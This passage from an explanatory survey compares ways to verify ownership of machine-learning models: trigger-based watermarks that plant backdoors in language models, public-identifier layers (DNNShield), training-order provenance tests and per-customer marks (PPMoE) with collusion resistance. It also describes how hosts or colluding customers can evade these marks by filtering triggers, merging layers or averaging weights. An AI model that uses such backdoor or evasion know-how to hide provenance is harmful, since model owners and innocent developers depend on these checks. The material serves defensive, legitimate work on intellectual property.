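where d measures how far apart marked and unmarked models' results are, in standard deviations, and the two Z values depend on the tolerated rates of false positives and misses. For a false positive rate of one in 10,000 and a 10% miss rate, the owner needs 54 queries if d is 1 and 214 if d is 0.5. Halving the signal thus quadruples the number of triggers that the owner has to expose.

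Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the trigger from the public. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes ZKROWNN, which lets an owner prove that a secret trigger makes a model produce the owner's mark. *PVMark* (2025) adds similar proofs to existing language-model watermarks so anyone can check the detection.

These proofs don't hide a trigger from a responder who runs the suspect model as a service, because the owner still has to send the trigger to that service. They can also make false claims harder to expose, because an accused developer who can't see the trigger can't check whether other honest models respond to it. The proof would have to cover that check as well.

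#### DNNShield's public identifiers

*DNNShield* (Stang, Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2024) aims to remove the need for secrecy. Before training, the owner adds layers containing fixed random numbers to the model. One type multiplies each value passing through it by its own number between −1 and 1. Another shifts the positions of the values. The rest of the model learns to work with these distortions, so it fails if somebody removes the layers or replaces their numbers. The owner can publish the numbers and reuse them as evidence.

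In one test, replacing the numbers in the multiplying layers with random ones reduced an image classifier's accuracy from about 70% to 10%. Fine-tuning barely changed the numbers, and their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.98. Stang and colleagues suggest 0.8 as the threshold for a match.

A thief can sometimes hide a multiplying layer by merging its factors into the weights of a neighbouring layer. The owner can recover the factors by dividing the altered weights by the originals. But a verifier who has both sets of weights could also compare them directly, which reduces the scheme's advantage over a white-box fingerprint.

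In exchange for openness, DNNShield requires the owner to choose it before training and the verifier to have the suspect model's weights. Its layers also reduced one classifier's accuracy from 98.9% to about 97.8%. Stang and colleagues call this negligible and note that an unprotected model trained from another random start reached only 97.2%. But these figures combine training and test images, so they are weak evidence about accuracy on new images. The experiments cover small image models, including a vision transformer, but no language model.

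A public identifier also can't show who used it first. A dishonest accuser could copy the numbers from someone else's published model into a new one, so the owner still needs a dated registration.

### The main types of scheme compared

The table describes typical schemes of each type, and individual designs can do better or worse.

| | Watermarks | White-box fingerprints | Black-box fingerprints |
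|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasiveness | Change the model, and triggers add a backdoor | Leave the model unchanged | Leave the model unchanged |
| Effectiveness | Random marks allow a calculated false positive rate | The best ones separate models well in LeaFBench, but most error rates are estimates | Most miss many derived language models, though TOPF is often much better |
| Robustness | Many survive fine-tuning, but informed hosts have defeated most of the trigger designs tested | The best ones survive fine-tuning and reordering; distillation into new weights defeats weight comparisons | A host can filter queries or alter answers |
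| Efficiency | Work before every release, then usually quick checks | Often under a minute per suspect, but hours or more if the scheme needs auxiliary models | From a few cents of queries to hours of searching for prompts |
| Access to the suspect model | Weights for marks in the weights, queries for triggers | Weights or internal activity | Queries |
| Use after release | Only on copies the owner still controls | Yes | Yes |
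| Tracing a leak to one customer | Possible if every copy has a different mark | Not possible if the copies are identical | Not possible if the copies are identical |

### An order for judging a scheme

No type is best in every row, so the choice depends on the dispute. An owner or verifier can narrow it down in this order:

1. Fix the definition of derivation, the access available to the tester and the abilities of the opponent.
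2. Set a maximum false positive rate.
3. Test the scheme on independent models that resemble the protected one, including models trained on the same data. If siblings count as independent, include models built from the same public base.
4. Test it against an opponent who knows the method.
5. Compare the utility loss and cost of the schemes that remain.

The definition has to come first because it determines which results are errors. AnaFP's weakness on distilled models, for example, doesn't matter to an owner who is only looking for copied weights. The false positive limit has to be set before the tests, or the designers can choose a threshold that suits their results. The limit can be looser for an owner looking for models to investigate than for one who is about to sue.

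The third step needs difficult cases because a scheme can easily distinguish models that have little in common. The fourth step is separate because ordinary fine-tuning isn't meant to avoid detection, although Shao and colleagues combine effectiveness and robustness in a single design objective.

#### Minimum conditions and matters of degree

An owner can reasonably trade one drawback for another when the owner bears both. Slower verification may be worth accepting in exchange for a smaller loss of accuracy, and a cheap scheme that misses some thefts may be better than one the owner can't afford. Utility loss, cost and detection rate are therefore usually matters of degree.

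False positives harm innocent developers, who gain nothing from a scheme being fast or non-invasive. Limiting false positives and resisting fabricated evidence are therefore minimum conditions for any scheme that supports accusations. Access is also a minimum condition, because a test that reads weights can't produce a verdict without them.

Robustness against the responder can be either a minimum condition or a matter of degree. If an owner only wants to catch careless thieves, it is a matter of degree, best measured by how hard the scheme is to evade. If a court will treat the lack of a match as proof of innocence, withstanding an informed opponent is a minimum condition. Utility can also become a minimum condition, for instance when a regulator has approved one exact file that the owner may not change.

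A total score hides these distinctions. Suppose a reviewer gives one scheme 10 points for non-invasiveness, 3 for effectiveness, 9 for robustness and 10 for efficiency, and gives another 6, 9, 7 and 6. The first wins by 32 to 28, even if it scored low on effectiveness because it flags one in ten independent models. The reviewer could give false positives more weight, but with any fixed weight, large enough gains elsewhere could still make up for them. Rejecting every scheme whose false-positive rate exceeds a set limit prevents this.

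### A laboratory whose weights are already public

Suppose a laboratory trained a language model from scratch and published its weights under a licence that requires attribution. It now suspects that a paid chatbot is built on those weights. It can only query the chatbot, and it assumes that the company running it knows the research on ownership verification. The laboratory decides not to accuse anyone unless the chance of a false positive is below one in 10,000.

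Wu and colleagues note that it is too late to add a watermark to a model that has already been released. For such a model, the most suitable test is probably the one in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, because it gives an exact p-value without relying on a secret. The test uses the order of the training data, so the laboratory must have shuffled its data and kept a record of the order.

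If the service returns only words, the laboratory must estimate the probabilities of the training passages from the chatbot's answers, which takes more queries. The laboratory can get a clearer signal by subtracting the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the same passages, because some passages are easier for every model to predict.

If the company blocks these queries, the laboratory can examine text that the chatbot has already produced. One method looks for overlaps with the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens. Another needs only a few hundred tokens, but the laboratory has to repeat the last part of its training, perhaps 1%, several times, with the data in a different order each time. It then checks whether the text is more probable under the original model than under the retrained ones. With n retrained models, an exact p-value can't be lower than 1/(n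 + 1), so a p-value of one in 10,000 would require 9,999 retrained models. The second method is better for deciding whether to investigate than for meeting the laboratory's limit.

A significant result would show that the chatbot depends in some way on the laboratory's training run. It might not show that the company used the weights, since a model trained on the laboratory model's answers could also pick up traces of the order. The laboratory could use the result to ask a court for access to the chatbot's weights and compare them directly. A result that isn't significant wouldn't clear the company, because further training can weaken the traces.

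If the laboratory didn't keep the training order, it could instead use Nikolić and colleagues' comparison with unrelated models. Similar training data can cause a match in that comparison, so a match would only be a reason to investigate.

### A company with 50 customers

A company about to license one model to 50 customers can still add a watermark. To trace a leak, it needs a different mark in each copy.

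The company also has to avoid falsely accusing the 49 customers who leaked nothing. If each of their marks has a 0.1% chance of matching by coincidence, independently of the others, the chance that at least one matches is 4.8%. To keep that chance below 1%, the company has to limit the chance of a coincidental match to about 0.02% per customer.

In *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) describe a way to mark the copies without training the model 50 times. Their scheme, PPMoE, works on mixture-of-experts models and relies on the router, which chooses the sub-networks, or experts, for each token. Each customer gets an eight-symbol code such as 31020501, with six possible symbols in each position. The company trains 48 small weight changes once, one for each symbol in each position, then adds the eight that represent a customer's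 code to that customer's copy. The 48 changes are enough for about 1.7 million codes.

Each position in the code has a secret trigger. When the trigger appears in a prompt, the weight change steers the router towards particular experts, which reveals the symbol. The company can read the code from the router's outputs, from the weights or, with only black-box access, from the probabilities of the output words. In tests on five models, PPMoE identified the right customer with up to 100% accuracy using white-box access and at least 98.8% using black-box access. The company would still have to check how often the test identifies a customer when it should identify none.

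The triggers are rare strings of punctuation or invented words, so a hostile host might recognise and block them. PPMoE also assumes that the unmarked weights stay secret and that a thief can't afford large-scale distillation. This company could not use PPMoE if it had already published the base model, or if its model had no experts.

#### Customers who combine their copies

Giving every customer a differently marked copy creates a weakness, because customers can compare their copies. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several users may work together to locate and remove the marks. Users can also average the weights of their copies. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the averaged model may not reliably match any of the original copies, and proposes making such combined models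 useless.

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues consider customers who run several copies of a model and withhold the answer whenever the copies disagree. If each mark appeared in only one customer's copy, this would hide every mark. The researchers therefore assign each mark to a random selection of copies. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and 2,048 marks, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving each mark, so it received about 500 on average.

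Three colluding customers would share about 29 of these marks. Their copies give the same marked answers to those questions, so the combined service does too. An innocent customer's copy would contain only about seven of the 29, which lets the owner identify at least one of the colluders. Detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 marks.

The number of marks needed grows very quickly with the number of colluders. Nasery and colleagues think large groups are unlikely because running K copies costs K times as much as running one. That argument doesn't apply to customers who average their weights, since they end up with a single model. PPMoE uses codes designed to resist averaging by groups up to a size the owner chooses in advance. With 50 customers, the company should estimate how many might collude before it assigns the codes.

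A correct match identifies which copy leaked but doesn't prove who leaked it. Somebody may have stolen the file from the customer. The company also knows every code, so it could make a customer's copy itself and leak it to create a claim for damages. To rule this out, an independent party could assign the codes, mark the copies and deliver them without giving the company access to the marked files.
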